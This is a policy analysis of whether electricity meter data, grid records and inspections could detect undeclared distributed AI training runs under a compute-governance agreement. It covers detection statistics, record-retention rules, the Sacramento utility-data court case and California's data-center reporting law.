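Small sites that work together on one run still count as a single cluster under the draft, so splitting the run would not make it legal. But the inspector would have to find the sites first, and Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, argues that sites this small would be "undetectable by thermal and electrical means". Rahman simulated runs of up to 740 days over a home-grade internet connection of 100 megabits a second. Two sites with $1.6 million of hardware could pass 10²⁴ operations. Reaching 10²⁵ took 34 sites and $31 million, although each of those sites would exceed the draft's memory limit. Reaching 10²⁶ took 4,706 sites and $3.8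 billion.

Parshall estimates that the largest of these runs would need far fewer sites. A site with sixteen H100s using 8-bit numbers at 40% utilization performs about 8.1 × 10²³ operations in 740 days, so 10²⁶ operations need at least 124 sites. The overhead of distributed training raises that to 131 without a memory constraint, or 298 if each site stays within the memory limit.

The figures of 4,706 and 298 differ mainly because Parshall assumes a connection ten times faster and uses a modified version of Rahman's simulator. He corrected its search for the best configuration and reduced the penalty for combining many copies of a model. Nobody has tested either version at this scale. Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 copies, and the largest published run of this type used about 4.8 × 10²³ operations.

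### A small site on its own meter

A site with 16 H100s draws about 26 kW, based on the earlier figure of 1.6 kW per chip with ordinary air conditioning. That is about as much as 20 American households use. Parshall puts the cooling overhead at 30 to 110%, which gives a range of 21 to 34 kW. Newer chips with the same computing capacity would need only 15 to 18 kW.

Such a load would be hard to hide in a house. The transformer on a residential street is typically rated at 25 to 50 kilovolt-amperes, so the load could take up half its capacity or more, and the house's air conditioning would have to run all winter.

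Most commercial buildings are too small as well. Parshall estimates from a 2018 federal survey that 943,000 of the country's 5.9 million commercial buildings, or 16%, average more than 25 kW. Load factor, which is average power divided by peak power, rules out more of them. A shop that averages 26 kW and peaks at 52 kW has a load factor of 0.5, which is typical of a business that closes at night, while a training site that averages 26 kW and peaks at 27 kW has a load factor of 0.96.

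Few ordinary buildings have loads that flat. In a collection of meter data, only 6 of 796 buildings averaging at least 50 kW had a load factor above 0.9 in their median month. Counting buildings that exceeded 0.9 in any single month raises the number to 32. The share was close to zero in a national computer model of commercial buildings, but that model makes buildings peakier than they really are.

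If the stricter measured share held for all 943,000 buildings, an inspector would have roughly 7,000 to check. The true number could be much higher, because the 796 buildings are mostly universities and public buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten list ordinary businesses that also draw power steadily, such as refrigerated buildings, telephone exchanges and factories with continuous processes, and a sample of campuses would miss most of these. They think power monitoring fails for small sites because even a site drawing 100 kW is one of millions of mid-size commercial customers. The survey suggests a smaller number, since fewer than a million US buildings average even 25 kW, but this doesn't affect their point about steady businesses.

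An operator could run the chips only half the time to look like a normal business, but that would double the number of chips needed and, at 16 chips to a site, the number of sites. It would be cheaper to switch on 26 kW of electric heaters for 15 minutes each month, which would double the recorded peak and halve the load factor while using less than 7 kWh of electricity. An inspector should therefore ask for the full interval readings and compare nights and weekends with working hours, because a site using the heaters would still draw 26 kW overnight.

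Utilities already search their meter data for unusual loads, including some much smaller than a data center's. Sacramento's utility has flagged homes averaging as little as 3.8 kW, and Malaysia's national utility used smart meters to find 5,133 cases of electricity theft between 2021 and 2025. But China's government missed or tolerated a great deal of cryptocurrency mining even with access to its own grid records. In June 2021, Sichuan province ordered 26 mining projects that the state grid company had flagged to close, and other provinces also ordered shutdowns. Cambridge University data cited by Parshall still put China at 22.3% of the world's Bitcoin computing that September, after showing almost none in August.

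### Energy balance on a feeder

Some operators might bypass the meter altogether. An energy balance can reveal this, because the power entering part of a network must equal the metered power leaving it plus losses. Suppose a feeder, one of the distribution lines leaving a substation, carries 6,000 kWh in an hour. The customers' meters add up to 5,794 kWh, and the utility expects to lose 180 kWh as heat in the wires and transformers. The unexplained energy is:

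6,000 − 5,794 − 180 = 26 kWh

The gap equals what a 16-chip site would use in an hour, but it might also be an error. A substation meter that reads 0.5% high would add 30 kWh to the gap, and a utility estimate of losses that is 10% too low would add another 18 kWh.

A sudden change in the gap is better evidence. If the gap stayed near zero until Tuesday night and has been about 26 kWh an hour ever since, a constant meter error can't explain the change. But if a site was already running when the records begin, its power use looks like part of the normal losses.

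Parshall tested the method on the Caltech campus network, using meters read every second. The unexplained power typically varied by 3.6 to 5.3 kW, so a 26 kW step was five to seven times the usual variation. About once a day, however, the unexplained power jumped by 19 to 24 kW without any hidden site, only 2 to 7 kW less than that step. He also had to count one metered circuit at 58% of its reading to make the power balance, and he could not explain why. The method would be even harder to apply to a utility feeder, which may serve more than a thousand customers, with meters that record every 15 to 60 minutes and have slightly unsynchronized clocks.

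Stolen power is easier to detect when supply and metered use are compared over a smaller area. China's State Grid compares them in each district served by a single transformer, and treats a monthly loss of more than 7% as abnormal. A 16-chip site uses about 19,000 kWh a month. In a district that normally loses 3%, a site stealing that much would push the loss above 7% if total supply were below about 475,000 kWh a month.

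An energy balance can reveal only electricity that no meter records. If the site has a working meter and pays its bills, its 26 kWh appears on both sides of the subtraction and cancels out.

| How the site gets its power | What its customer meter shows | What an energy balance shows |
|---|---|---|
| Through its own meter | A high, flat load | Nothing |
| By bypassing the meter | Little or nothing | An unexplained gap |
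| Through a larger customer's meter | A modest addition to that customer's load | Nothing |

### Electricity theft in British Columbia

Parshall's main example of a successful search involves cannabis growers in British Columbia, who stole electricity for their lamps. BC Hydro, the province's public utility, estimated that it was losing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year to theft before it introduced smart meters, an average of 97 MW. Its *Smart Metering Infrastructure Program Business Case* (2011) put the lost revenue at about $100 million a year. *Smart Metering program*, a later BC Hydro fact sheet, reports that more than 60% of growing operations were stealing power.

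These sites were similar in scale to a 16-chip training site. Parshall puts each at 20 to 40 kW, based largely on police files that indicate about 36 lamps per site, or 20 to 32 kW of lighting. With that lighting load alone, 850 gigawatt-hours would have supplied 3,000 to 4,800 sites. According to an American model he cites, fans and cooling could bring a whole site to between 58 and 83 kW. In that case, there were fewer sites, and each was easier to find than a 16-chip site would be.

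According to Infrastructure BC's *Smart Metering Program*, the plan included new meters on feeders and transformers to measure the supply to small areas. BC Hydro first intended to install 30,000 of these meters but settled for about 9,000 measuring points, or about six per feeder. Most were devices already on its network.

BC Hydro's documents support a weaker claim than Parshall's summary, which credits this work with cutting theft by over 80%. After finishing the program at the end of 2015, BC Hydro wrote that it was "now expecting" a reduction of more than 80%, compared with the 75% in its business case. The later fact sheet, as Parshall quotes it, describes the reduction as achieved and credits smart meters in general. Both figures are the utility's own estimates. An opposition politician disputed BC Hydro's account of the program, and the utility replied in an open letter that his statements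 were misleading and untrue.

The timing also makes it unlikely that feeder balancing caused most of the drop in theft. According to filings that Parshall quotes in his appendix, theft had been falling since 2012, but BC Hydro began using data from its grid devices in the theft search only in October 2014. It introduced balancing across feeders even later. He concludes that customer meters and transformer data caused the early reduction. The case is good evidence that a utility can find thousands of hidden loads of roughly this size when their owners steal the power, but much weaker evidence that it can find them when the owners pay for it.

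### Searching for the training pulse from upstream

Faster instruments on a feeder might detect the regular rise and fall in a training job's power draw, even if its owner pays for the electricity. To test this, Parshall added power logs from real jobs to recordings from three Caltech meters. The draw of one job, which fine-tuned a language model on 16 H100s, rose and fell by about 2.4 kW every ten seconds, which is slow enough for a meter that takes one reading a second to record.

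The result depended mostly on the wiring. When he put the whole load on one of the three wires, a detector that compared that wire with the other two found the job in every hour at the two smaller meters. With the better of two settings, it also found the job in every hour at the campus's main supply, which carries about 5.5 megavolt-amperes. When he spread the load evenly over all three wires, the job was mostly indistinguishable from the background. An operator trying to hide would have good reason to spread the load evenly.

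False alarms rule out a national search for now. Parshall set the detector to raise about one false alarm a day on each feeder. The United States has roughly 200,000 feeders, so a national search would raise about six million false alarms a month. The method could help confirm a suspicion about a particular building if someone installed a fast enough recorder.

### Sites behind a larger customer's meter

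A careful operator would put the chips inside a larger business and let that business pay the electricity bill. Parshall assumes that nobody would notice a site that used less than a fifth of its host's power. A 26 kW site would therefore need a host that averages at least 128 kW, and he estimates that the United States has roughly 235,000 such hosts. Inspectors can use meter data to find the businesses large enough to be worth visiting, but not to determine which of them have hidden chips.

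To calculate the number of visits needed, suppose S sites are hidden among N possible hosts, one per host, and the inspector visits k hosts chosen at random.

1. The chance that the inspector visits the host of a particular site is k ÷ N.
2. If a visit to the right host finds the chips with probability d, the site escapes with probability 1 − d · k ÷ N.
3. All S sites escape with a probability of about (1 − d · k ÷ N)^S.
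4. If the inspector wants a probability g of finding at least one site, this must equal 1 − g.

Solving for k gives:

k = N · [1 − (1 − g)^(1/S)] ÷ d

For a run of 10²⁶ operations, S is 131. With g at 95% and every visit successful, the term in square brackets is 1 − 0.05^(1/131), or 0.0226. The inspector therefore has to visit 2.26% of the 235,000 hosts, or about 5,300 over two years (2,650 a year). For comparison, the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

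If all the sites were running from the start, the chance of finding a site in the first year would be about 77%. The operator also gains nothing by choosing one host on the list over another, because each is equally likely to get a visit.

An operator that needs more sites is easier to detect. If Rahman's count of 4,706 sites is right, about 75 visits a year would be enough. Finishing the run faster wouldn't help the operator either. Rahman's 740-day limit assumes that an agreement has slowed AI progress. Without that slowdown, a run started later with better chips and software would overtake one that took so long. At today's pace of progress, the limit would be about four and a half months. The operator would then need more than five times as many sites, and the inspector would still need about the same number of visits a year.

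Small runs are much harder to detect. The table gives Parshall's figures for a 95% chance of finding at least one site within two years, assuming memory is not a constraint.

| Operations in the run | 16-chip sites needed | Visits a year if every visit succeeds | Visits a year if half succeed | Visits a year if the size of the sites is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 13 | 24,112 | 48,224 | 39,966 |
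| 10²⁶ | 131 | 2,649 | 5,297 | 6,748 |
| 10²⁷ | 1,313 | 267 | 534 | 804 |

The MIRI draft, which is the source of the 16-chip threshold, would ban runs a tenth the size of the smallest in the table. Two 16-chip sites could complete a run that size, 10²⁴ operations, in two years. By the same formula, the inspector would need about 91,000 visits a year to have a 95% chance of finding one of them. Random inspection is therefore a poor way to enforce the draft agreement.

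Using a few larger sites would not help the operator much, because large hosts are scarce. A site with 2,048 chips draws 3.3 MW, and Parshall estimates that fewer than a thousand customers could hide one. A single site of that size could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations, but about 330 visits a year would be enough to find it. The figure for successful visits is highest in the table's last column because an inspector who doesn't know the size of the sites has to cover both large and small hosts.

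### Less favorable estimates

An inspector could visit the right building and still miss the chips, because the operator might have switched them off, moved them or disguised them as ordinary servers. Nobody has measured how often this would happen. If half of visits failed, the inspector would need about 5,300 visits a year for the 10²⁶ run. A return visit could also fail, since chips that were well hidden the first time probably still are. Repeated failures matter most for runs on only one or two sites, where the inspector would have to return to the same hosts.

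The calculation also assumes that the utility's data would reveal every site using more than a fifth of its host's power. Parshall tested a simple screen for such sites on 804 real meters, flagging any customer whose monthly energy use rose by at least 20% and stayed up for six months. The screen missed 17 to 26% of sites whose host's own load was between one and five times the site's. An inspector would have to add those hosts back to the list for random visits, which nearly doubles the number of visits needed. If visits also fail half the time, the total for the 10²⁶ run is about 10,000 visits a year. This kind of screen would also miss a site already running when the records began.

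The inspector would also have to check flags on innocent customers. The same screen flagged 17 of the 804 meters when no hidden site had been added. Parshall counts 1.22 million US customer accounts that average at least as much as a 16-chip site. If the screen flagged the same share of them, the inspector would have about 26,000 to look into, roughly ten times the number of random visits in the favorable case. Many would have an obvious explanation, such as a new production line, and might not need a visit. The sample is too small and too heavily weighted toward campuses to support a precise figure, but the headline estimate omits the work of checking flags.

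If the screen did not work, the inspector could choose accounts to visit at random from all 1.22 million. Even if every visit were successful, the 10²⁶ run would require about 14,000 visits a year, so a perfect screen reduces the work only about fivefold.

Whether 95% is a high enough target depends on what the operator stands to gain. Parshall uses a simple model in which cheating is worthwhile if the chance of being caught is below gain ÷ (gain + penalty). A 95% chance of being caught would deter an operator who valued success at up to 19 times the penalty. An operator who expected a decisive advantage from the AI model might value success more than that.

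Finding one site would not necessarily stop the run either. Rahman notes that newer training methods can tolerate the loss of individual sites, and recommends inspecting suspected sites at the same time. But one site could contain evidence that leads to the others, and any of the people needed to install and maintain a large network might report it. Parshall estimates that repairs at 131 sites would require at least one or two full-time technicians, not counting electricians or anyone at the host businesses who noticed the equipment.

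### Meters, countries and declared data centers

All these figures assume that the meter records are accurate and that the sites buy their power from the grid. The first assumption is reasonable when a government is searching its own territory for a private developer, the case Parshall has in mind. It is much weaker if the government itself is hiding the chips, since it may be able to alter the records. A site that generates its own power could escape the customer-meter checks altogether.

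The host counts come from American surveys, mostly from 2018 and 2022, and Parshall had to model the number of very large industrial hosts. Other countries have different buildings and different numbers of smart meters. The number of visits needed is proportional to the number of hosts. If an operator spread 131 sites over several countries, each country would still have to inspect about 2.3% of its hosts to keep the overall chance of detection at 95%. Inspections could not find any sites in a country that refused them, so the other countries would have to visit a larger share of their hosts.

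More efficient chips would also make the search harder. If a 16-chip site drew only 15 kW, a host averaging 75 kW would be large enough to hide it, so the inspector would have more hosts to check.

Parshall excludes declared data centers from the 235,000 hosts because he assumes that inspectors check them separately. This exclusion is large, since by his one-fifth rule the 100 MW example site could hide 20 MW, enough for about 15,000 H100s at that site's cooling efficiency. A hidden group of 16 chips would be far too small for the site's billing meter to detect, because the meter's permitted error is about eight times the group's power.

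He treats cryptocurrency mines as declared sites too. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a federal count of 137 US mines with a combined capacity of about 10,275 MW, and their steady loads would hide AI chips very well. An agreement that covered only AI chips might not require mine owners to declare anything, because Bitcoin machines cannot train AI models. If it didn't, an inspector would have to add the mines to the list of places that could house undeclared AI chips.

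## How long the records last and who can obtain them

An inspector has very little time to secure the recordings that best distinguish training from other computing, because one North American reliability standard requires companies to keep them retrievable for only ten days. US federal rules require demand-meter records to be kept for at least one year and some accounting records for at least ten. Demand-meter records can show when a run took place but cannot identify it. Utilities also owe their customers confidentiality, which makes the records harder to obtain. In January 2026 a California court found that Sacramento's utility had broken state law by giving police electricity data on whole zip codes.

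### Minimum periods in US rules

The federal rules, *Preservation of Records of Public Utilities and Licensees* in the Code of Federal Regulations, apply to utilities under FERC's jurisdiction, which excludes most government-owned ones. Other laws may require utilities to keep records longer. The rules date from 1972, and parts still describe paper records. The schedule lists "demand meter record cards" and charts, but not interval data, control-room telemetry or synchrophasors.

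A utility may destroy any record that the retention schedule doesn't list. But if it replaces a listed record with a new kind, it has to keep the new one for the listed period. Digital interval readings have largely replaced demand cards, so the one-year minimum for the cards probably applies to the readings too. The rule for telemetry is less clear, because an archive of control-room readings might count as a substation log, which the utility must keep for three years, or as an unlisted record, which it can delete at any time.

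Version 3 of NERC's disturbance-monitoring standard sets a ten-day retention period for fast recordings at the locations it covers. NERC has worked on later versions, so an inspector would need to check which one applied on the dates of the run.

| Record | Minimum period | What it could show of the 100 MW run |
|---|---|---|
| Fault recordings and continuous disturbance recordings | Retrievable for 10 days, including the day of recording | The iteration cadence, if the recording is continuous and the site does not smooth its load |
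| Demand-meter records | 1 year | Start, end and longer outages |
| Substation logs and system operators' daily logs | 3 years | Switching and outages, and the load if the logs include it |
| Monthly revenue summaries | 5 years | Revenue from a whole class of customers |
| Contracts for connections that the customer helped pay for | 4 years after the contract expires | Terms of the connection, possibly including its size |
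| General and subsidiary ledgers | 10 years | Possibly the site's monthly charges |
| Transformer histories | Life of the transformer | Equipment that supplied the site |

The NERC standard also sets much longer retention periods, but these apply to proof of compliance, such as an equipment specification or a station drawing. Companies must keep most of this proof for three years and the list of places that need fault recorders for five. A transmission owner could therefore pass an audit three years after the run with a complete file on its recorder but no readings from the run. Recordings that NERC or a regional body requested at the time are more likely to survive, because the owner must keep evidence for three years of what it handed over.

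Some older disturbance recorders can't record continuously. Version 3 allows them to save at least three minutes of data when the grid's frequency or voltage moves outside set limits. At one iteration a second, three minutes would cover about 180 iterations, but only if a disturbance triggered the recorder during the run.

These rules are American, and other countries set their own retention periods. If an agreement relied on national rules, the same violation could remain open to investigation for much longer in one country than in another.

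### What remains of the 100 MW run

Suppose every company with records of the 90-day run deletes them as soon as the rules in the table allow. During the run, the fast recordings cover at most its latest ten days. An inspector who learns of the run two weeks after it ends can no longer look for the cadence, because the fast recordings are gone. But all 8,640 quarter-hour readings still exist, so the inspector can date the start, the end and the longer outages.

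Interval readings disappear when they are a year old, so those from the first day of the run are lost about nine months after it ends. The start date can then no longer be determined from them, and about three months later neither can the end date. The inspector in the earlier example, who arrives in September to ask about a run in March, would be in time for the interval readings but about five months too late for the fast recordings.

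A year after the run, the inspector may have only the substation and control-room logs. If these include regular load readings, they could be at least as useful as the billing records. If they record only switching operations and equipment faults, they would show when the site was connected but not how much power it used.

After five years, most of the remaining records are financial. Many utilities track what each customer owes in a subsidiary ledger, which the ten-year minimum would cover. The inspector could try to estimate the customer's electricity use from the monthly charge and the published rates, which the utility must keep for six years after it stops using them.

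A ledger that listed only the total payment would be ambiguous. Suppose the rates were $50 for each MWh and $10,000 for each megawatt of peak demand. A site that drew a steady 100 MW for a month would owe $3.6 million for energy and $1 million for demand, or $4.6 million in total. A site that peaked at 150 MW but used only 62,000 MWh that month would owe the same total. If the ledger listed the two charges separately, the inspector could tell these two cases apart.

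The most revealing recordings tend to disappear first, though a detailed substation log might outlast the coarser billing record. All these retention periods are minimums. A utility may have chosen to keep its interval data for a decade, so an inspector should ask before assuming that the data are gone.

### Losing detail with age

A record can also survive in a less useful form. Suppose a grid operator keeps four-second telemetry for a year, then replaces it with averages. If a site that normally draws 100 MW dropped to 30 MW for ten minutes during a restart, the hourly average would fall noticeably, but the daily average would still be 99.5 MW, which a small change in cooling could also produce. Keeping each day's lowest reading alongside the average would preserve evidence of the drop to 30 MW.

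The cadence of power pulses is easier to lose. Reducing a synchrophasor archive from 30 readings a second to one-second averages would keep only 11% of the amplitude of a pulse at 0.9 cycles per second, and no later analysis could restore the rest.

An archive that compresses its data by saving a reading only when the load has moved by more than 2 MW will keep the restart but may miss the 500 kW block of hidden servers from the earlier example. It will also have long gaps, during which the load may have been steady or the link may have failed. The inspector would need the link's status records to tell which.

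The ten-day limit probably reflects what engineers need, since they usually know within days that a disturbance is worth investigating. Fault recorders often have a fixed amount of memory and overwrite their oldest data, but that is a weak reason for the limit because storage is now cheap. By Parshall's figure, ten days of a full synchrophasor stream take up less than 7 gigabytes.

Replacing a meter can destroy readings that the utility never uploaded, such as a one-minute log stored only in the meter. If the utility also discarded its record of the old meter's multiplier, an inspector could use the surviving readings to determine the pattern of the load but not its size.

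When a utility moves records covered by the federal rules to a new storage medium, it must verify and document the transfer and keep the software and equipment needed to read the records. If it loses or destroys records before the required retention period ends, it must file a certified statement with FERC within 90 days of discovering the loss that lists the missing records and explains how the loss happened. An inspector who finds a gap within that retention period should ask for this statement.

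### Who may ask for the records

The simplest way to obtain the records is with the customer's consent. The owner of a declared facility could authorize its utility to release the site's readings to an inspector, and an agreement could make that authorization part of the declaration. The utility would then send the data directly to the inspector, so the owner would have no chance to edit them.

If a data center doesn't consent to the release of its records, the utility has several reasons to refuse. State law may protect customer data, and the supply contract may contain a nondisclosure clause. The data center may also claim that its readings are trade secrets. California law defines a trade secret as information that has economic value because others don't know it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Interval readings could plausibly qualify, since a competitor could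 use them to work out when a developer started a large training run. However, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1577* (2026), an owner can't use California's trade-secret privilege where it would tend to conceal fraud or otherwise cause injustice, a limit that might help an inspector.

Fast recordings show how the network behaves under stress, so grid companies also have security reasons to keep them private. The NERC standard requires recorder owners to provide data within 30 days of a request, but only to NERC, its regional bodies and the regional grid coordinators, so it gives an inspector checking an AI agreement no right to the recordings.

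A government could also compel disclosure. Parshall notes that US search-and-seizure law protects commercial customers less than residential ones, and that administrative warrants are possible. Such a warrant authorizes a regulatory inspection without evidence that a particular business has committed a crime. That would help a US agency, but a foreign inspector would probably have to ask the US government to obtain and share the records, and so would depend on the government whose compliance was in question.

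### The Sacramento case

A case against the Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD) shows that the law on electricity records goes beyond constitutional protection. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, helped three petitioners challenge how the utility searched its meter data for unusual loads.

For more than a decade, SMUD worked with Sacramento police and other agencies to look for cannabis growers. EFF reports that police asked the utility several times a year to search the records of all 650,000 customers for heavy monthly use. The utility also analyzed hourly readings for suspicious patterns, and it gave police more than 33,000 tips about supposedly high-use households.

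Customers could face serious consequences. According to EFF's *Asian American Liberation Network v. SMUD, et al*, an account by the petitioners' own lawyers, the city imposed nearly $100 million in fines on property owners in two years, and more than 85% of the fines went to owners of Asian descent. The account also alleges that a SMUD analyst avoided searching a mostly white neighborhood and that a police official removed non-Asian names from one list.

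One petitioner, Alfonso Nguyen, says that sheriff's deputies came to his home twice without a warrant. On the first visit, he says, a deputy pushed his wheelchair aside to get in and search. On the second, the deputies said SMUD had told them he used too much electricity, and they accused him of growing cannabis, which he says he has never done. SMUD later admitted to him that it had given the deputies his data.

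Two residents, Nguyen and Khurshid Khoja, and a community group, the Asian American Liberation Network, sued SMUD, its chief executive, the city and the police chief in September 2022. The Sacramento County Superior Court ruled in November 2025, and its *Judgment Granting in Part and Denying in Part Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2026), dated January 8, sets out the decision.

The two residents won their claim against SMUD and its chief executive under a state law on the confidentiality of customer data. SMUD had given police customers' names, addresses and electricity use in response to regular requests covering whole zip codes. Police made the requests on a form that SMUD had drafted, with a statement about an "ongoing investigation" already printed on it. The court held that these regular requests, with no report or other evidence of a crime, did not count as an ongoing investigation. It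 ordered SMUD to stop giving police zip-code data unless there was an ongoing investigation.

The other claims failed. The court rejected the argument that the program violated the California constitution's search-and-seizure clause, as well as all claims against the city and the police chief. It also found that the community group had no standing to sue. EFF disagrees with the constitutional ruling and argues the court overlooked that SMUD was analyzing detailed meter data for the police.

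A search for undeclared computing would work similarly. A utility would screen every account for heavy, steady use and pass on the suspicious ones, most of which would belong to innocent customers. By the rough estimate in the previous section, a national screen for hidden 16-chip sites could flag about 26,000 ordinary customers. Having the utility do the analysis would not avoid the legal problem, because SMUD did the analysis itself and still broke the law by disclosing the results.

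The ruling does not necessarily prohibit such a search. It comes from a trial court and concerns data on residents that a public utility gave to police. The search for AI chips would mostly cover businesses, and the agency running it might not be a police force. But an agency that relied only on businesses' weaker constitutional protection could still lose under a confidentiality statute, as SMUD did. A law that expressly authorizes the search and limits what the agency can do when it flags a customer would be safer.

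Checking a declared site is much easier to justify because the inspector can name the account and the dates and needs no data on anyone else.

### What governments collect about data-center energy

Governments could also require data centers to report their own energy use. According to Maksimov's *Information Is Power*, US operators faced no standard requirement when the paper was written to report how much electricity they used or how their load behaved. They did tell the utility their expected peak demand when they applied for a connection.

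Voluntary reports don't fill the gap because most large cloud companies publish one electricity total for the whole organization. Amazon's figure, for example, could combine its data centers with its warehouses and grocery stores. Maksimov cites a 2024 review of thirteen major AI data-center operators, which found that only Google had published the electricity use of its AI hardware and only Meta and Apple regularly reported their data centers separately.

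Maksimov wants Congress to direct the Energy Information Administration to run a mandatory reporting system. Operators would report separately on computing equipment, cooling and power delivery, and would divide their AI workloads into training and inference. The system is meant to improve grid planning, but an inspector could also compare the reported split between training and inference with the owner's own declaration. In its May 2026 alert, NERC asks grid planners to collect a similar declaration.

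California went further than the voluntary system in 2026. An earlier bill requiring data centers to disclose their electricity use had stalled in the state Senate (CalMatters, 2025). On September 21, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed seven data-center bills, a change from his past vetoes (CalMatters, *Newsom clamps down on California data centers as voters turn against*, 2026). Xinhua's *California enacts 7 laws tightening data center rules* (2026) reports that the package also covers water supply, environmental review and who pays for grid upgrades.

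The most useful of the seven for an inspector is AB 1577, whose text appears in CalMatters' *AB 1577* (2026). It applies to data centers with an electrical capacity of at least 10 MW. Their operators must report to the California Energy Commission at least once a year, normally with separate figures for each month. The required information includes:

- total energy use and maximum load
- the capacity of the computing equipment
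- power usage effectiveness, which is the site's total energy divided by the energy its computing equipment uses
- electricity generated and used on site, by type of generation
- fuel burned by on-site generators
- the type and capacity of any energy storage

Some of these figures would provide information that the billing meter can't. The earlier estimate of computing at the example site assumed that cooling and other overheads added 30%. A reported power usage effectiveness, such as 1.1 or 1.6, would replace that assumption with a figure for the site. The generation and fuel data cover activity behind the meter. However, the operator supplies all these figures, so an inspector would still need the utility's readings to check them.

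The law does not require operators to report what the computing is for. They also report totals for the whole facility, including tenants' equipment, so the totals would not show one customer's training run separately.

### How far the reports fall short

A meter that records every 15 minutes at the example site produces 35,040 readings a year. The California report would contain twelve energy totals and twelve peaks, so it would have the same limits as a year of monthly bills.

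A single annual total would show even less. If the site drew 100 MW for the 90 days of the run and 30 MW for the rest of the year, it would use 414,000 MWh, about the same as a site that drew a steady 47 MW all year and never had a comparable run.

Timing is a second weakness. If the report for a calendar year were due the following April, an odd figure for January would reach the Energy Commission about 15 months later. By then, the one-year minimum for keeping January's meter records would have expired. An inspector who used annual reports to decide which interval readings to request would often be too late for the early months.

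An outside inspector would not see the site's figures, because the Energy Commission must publish the information in anonymized and aggregated form, and neither the commission nor local agencies may release it in a way that reveals a particular data center's energy use. During the debate, the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "highly intrusive" and warned that it would expose sensitive operational information. The Little Hoover Commission, a state oversight body that supported the bill, had recommended that regulators get confidential access to facility-level data.

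The final law is closer to confidential access than the June version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee analyzed. The June version would have let owners apply for an exemption from reporting data whose disclosure would jeopardize trade secrets. Regulators would never have received the exempted data, so they could not have shared it later, even in confidence. The final version instead lets operators identify information they believe the law protects from disclosure.

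AB 1577 also leaves disclosure duties under other laws intact, so a law implementing an international agreement could require the same operators to give an inspector the same figures.

### What an agreement would have to add

Federal rules require a utility involved in litigation or government proceedings to keep all relevant records, even after the normal retention period ends. An agreement could require member states to treat an inspection as such a proceeding. That would protect the interval data if the inspector acted within the year, but it would rarely save the fast recordings, because a preservation order would have to arrive within ten days.

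For declared sites, the duty to preserve records would therefore have to apply from the start. Storage would cost little. A full synchrophasor stream from one site takes up about 240 gigabytes a year, so five years of recordings from 500 sites would need about 600 terabytes. Installing recorders at sites that lack a suitable one would cost more.

An agreement could also set different rules for preserving data and disclosing it. The utility would keep the full record sealed, and an inspector who wanted to open it would have to name a site, a period and a reason. This would protect most of what a data center regards as confidential. It would not support a general search for undeclared computing, which requires readings from many customers whom nobody yet suspects. An agreement that allowed such a search would need separate rules on which accounts a utility may screen and what evidence justifies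 a visit.

The grid operator or a body outside the country could keep a second copy of the records. This would guard against accidental loss and let the inspector check the utility's archive for alterations. If the copy were encrypted and someone else kept the key, the outside body could store it without being able to read it.

The parties would also have to agree on formats. NERC's standard is a useful model for fast recordings because it specifies the file type, file naming and a clock accuracy of two milliseconds. For billing data and telemetry, an inspector may not be able to work out how much power the site used during the run from the readings alone. Each file should therefore state the time zone, the length of the interval, the meter's multiplier, and whether a value is an average or a single reading, and it should mark any estimates.

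Finally, an agreement would have to cover facilities that domestic reporting laws leave out. AB 1577 exempts publicly owned facilities and publicly funded research and national-security facilities. Those exemptions may make sense in a law about grid planning, but a government could use such sites to train a model in secret.

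## Whether a state can falsify the records

A utility loses money if a company hides a data center's electricity use from it, so it has a reason to catch the company. A state that owns the utility does not face that opposition. It could change a 100 MW site's readings, along with the other readings that contradicted them, and the standard test for bad grid data would not flag the result. The state has much less control over meters that belong to an inspector or a neighboring country, and over satellite photographs of power lines and cooling equipment.

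Much of the research on grid records doesn't address whether a state could falsify them. Parshall assumes that the meter records are accurate, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't cover how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home. Scher and Thiergart do start from the hard case of well-resourced states trying to evade an agreement.

### Companies, states and who owns the grid

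If the owner of the 100 MW site rigged the billing meter to record 80 MW, the utility would lose about $920,000 a month at the rates used earlier ($50 for each MWh and $10,000 for each megawatt of peak demand). The utility could trace the loss because its substation meters would still show the missing 20 MW. *EnThM* (Banerjee, Mitra and Roy Chowdhury, 2026) automates this kind of check. It tests metering data against totals at several levels of the distribution network, allowing for daily and seasonal changes, and reports high accuracy on benchmark consumption data. But this kind of check works because the utility controls every meter except the thief's.

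A state could tell the utility to record 80 MW and tell the grid operator to accept the figure. If it owned both, the lost revenue would only move money between two parts of the same government. The regulator would have no reason to investigate, or orders not to. The bill, the settlement account and the regulator's file would then all reflect the same decision, so an inspector would learn very little from their agreement.

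China comes close to this arrangement. China Daily's *State Grid Corporation of China (SGCC)* (2019) describes State Grid as a state holding company and the world's largest utility, whose core business is building and operating power grids. State Grid is therefore both a utility and a grid operator. The Chinese government wholly owns the commission that supervises state-owned companies, according to Global Energy Monitor's *State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission*.

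The US grid has many owners. Investors own Georgia Power and Dominion, Sacramento's utility is a public district, cooperatives serve many rural areas, and the federal government owns the Tennessee Valley Authority. A secret federal program to falsify records would usually need help from at least one company the government does not own, and probably from a separate grid operator, and either could refuse, sue or leak the plan.

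That is real protection, but a government can also control a utility it doesn't own. It can bind a private utility to secrecy by law or contract, and utilities sometimes go along with official requests for years. Sacramento's utility gave customer data to the police for more than a decade before a court stopped it. An inspector should therefore ask who owns each organization that holds a copy of the record, and who else could give it orders.

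### Where a false figure could enter

Several parties handle a meter reading before it becomes part of a national statistic. The table lists the four main points where someone could change the reading.

| Point of entry | What it takes | Who would be involved | Where the true figure could survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The meter | Access to the meter, its transformers or its multiplier | Meter technicians and whoever certifies the installation | Substation meters, telemetry, a separate check meter |
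| The link to the utility | Control of the communications for as long as the deception lasts | Network staff | The meter's own running register |
| The database | Authority to change stored readings and everything calculated from them | Metering, billing and settlement staff, often in two organizations | The meter, backups, telemetry archives, bank records |
| Published statistics | A changed total | A few statisticians and their superiors | All the underlying records |

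A false figure at the meter carries into every later copy, as a wrong multiplier does. The inspector can catch it only by measuring the same power at another point.

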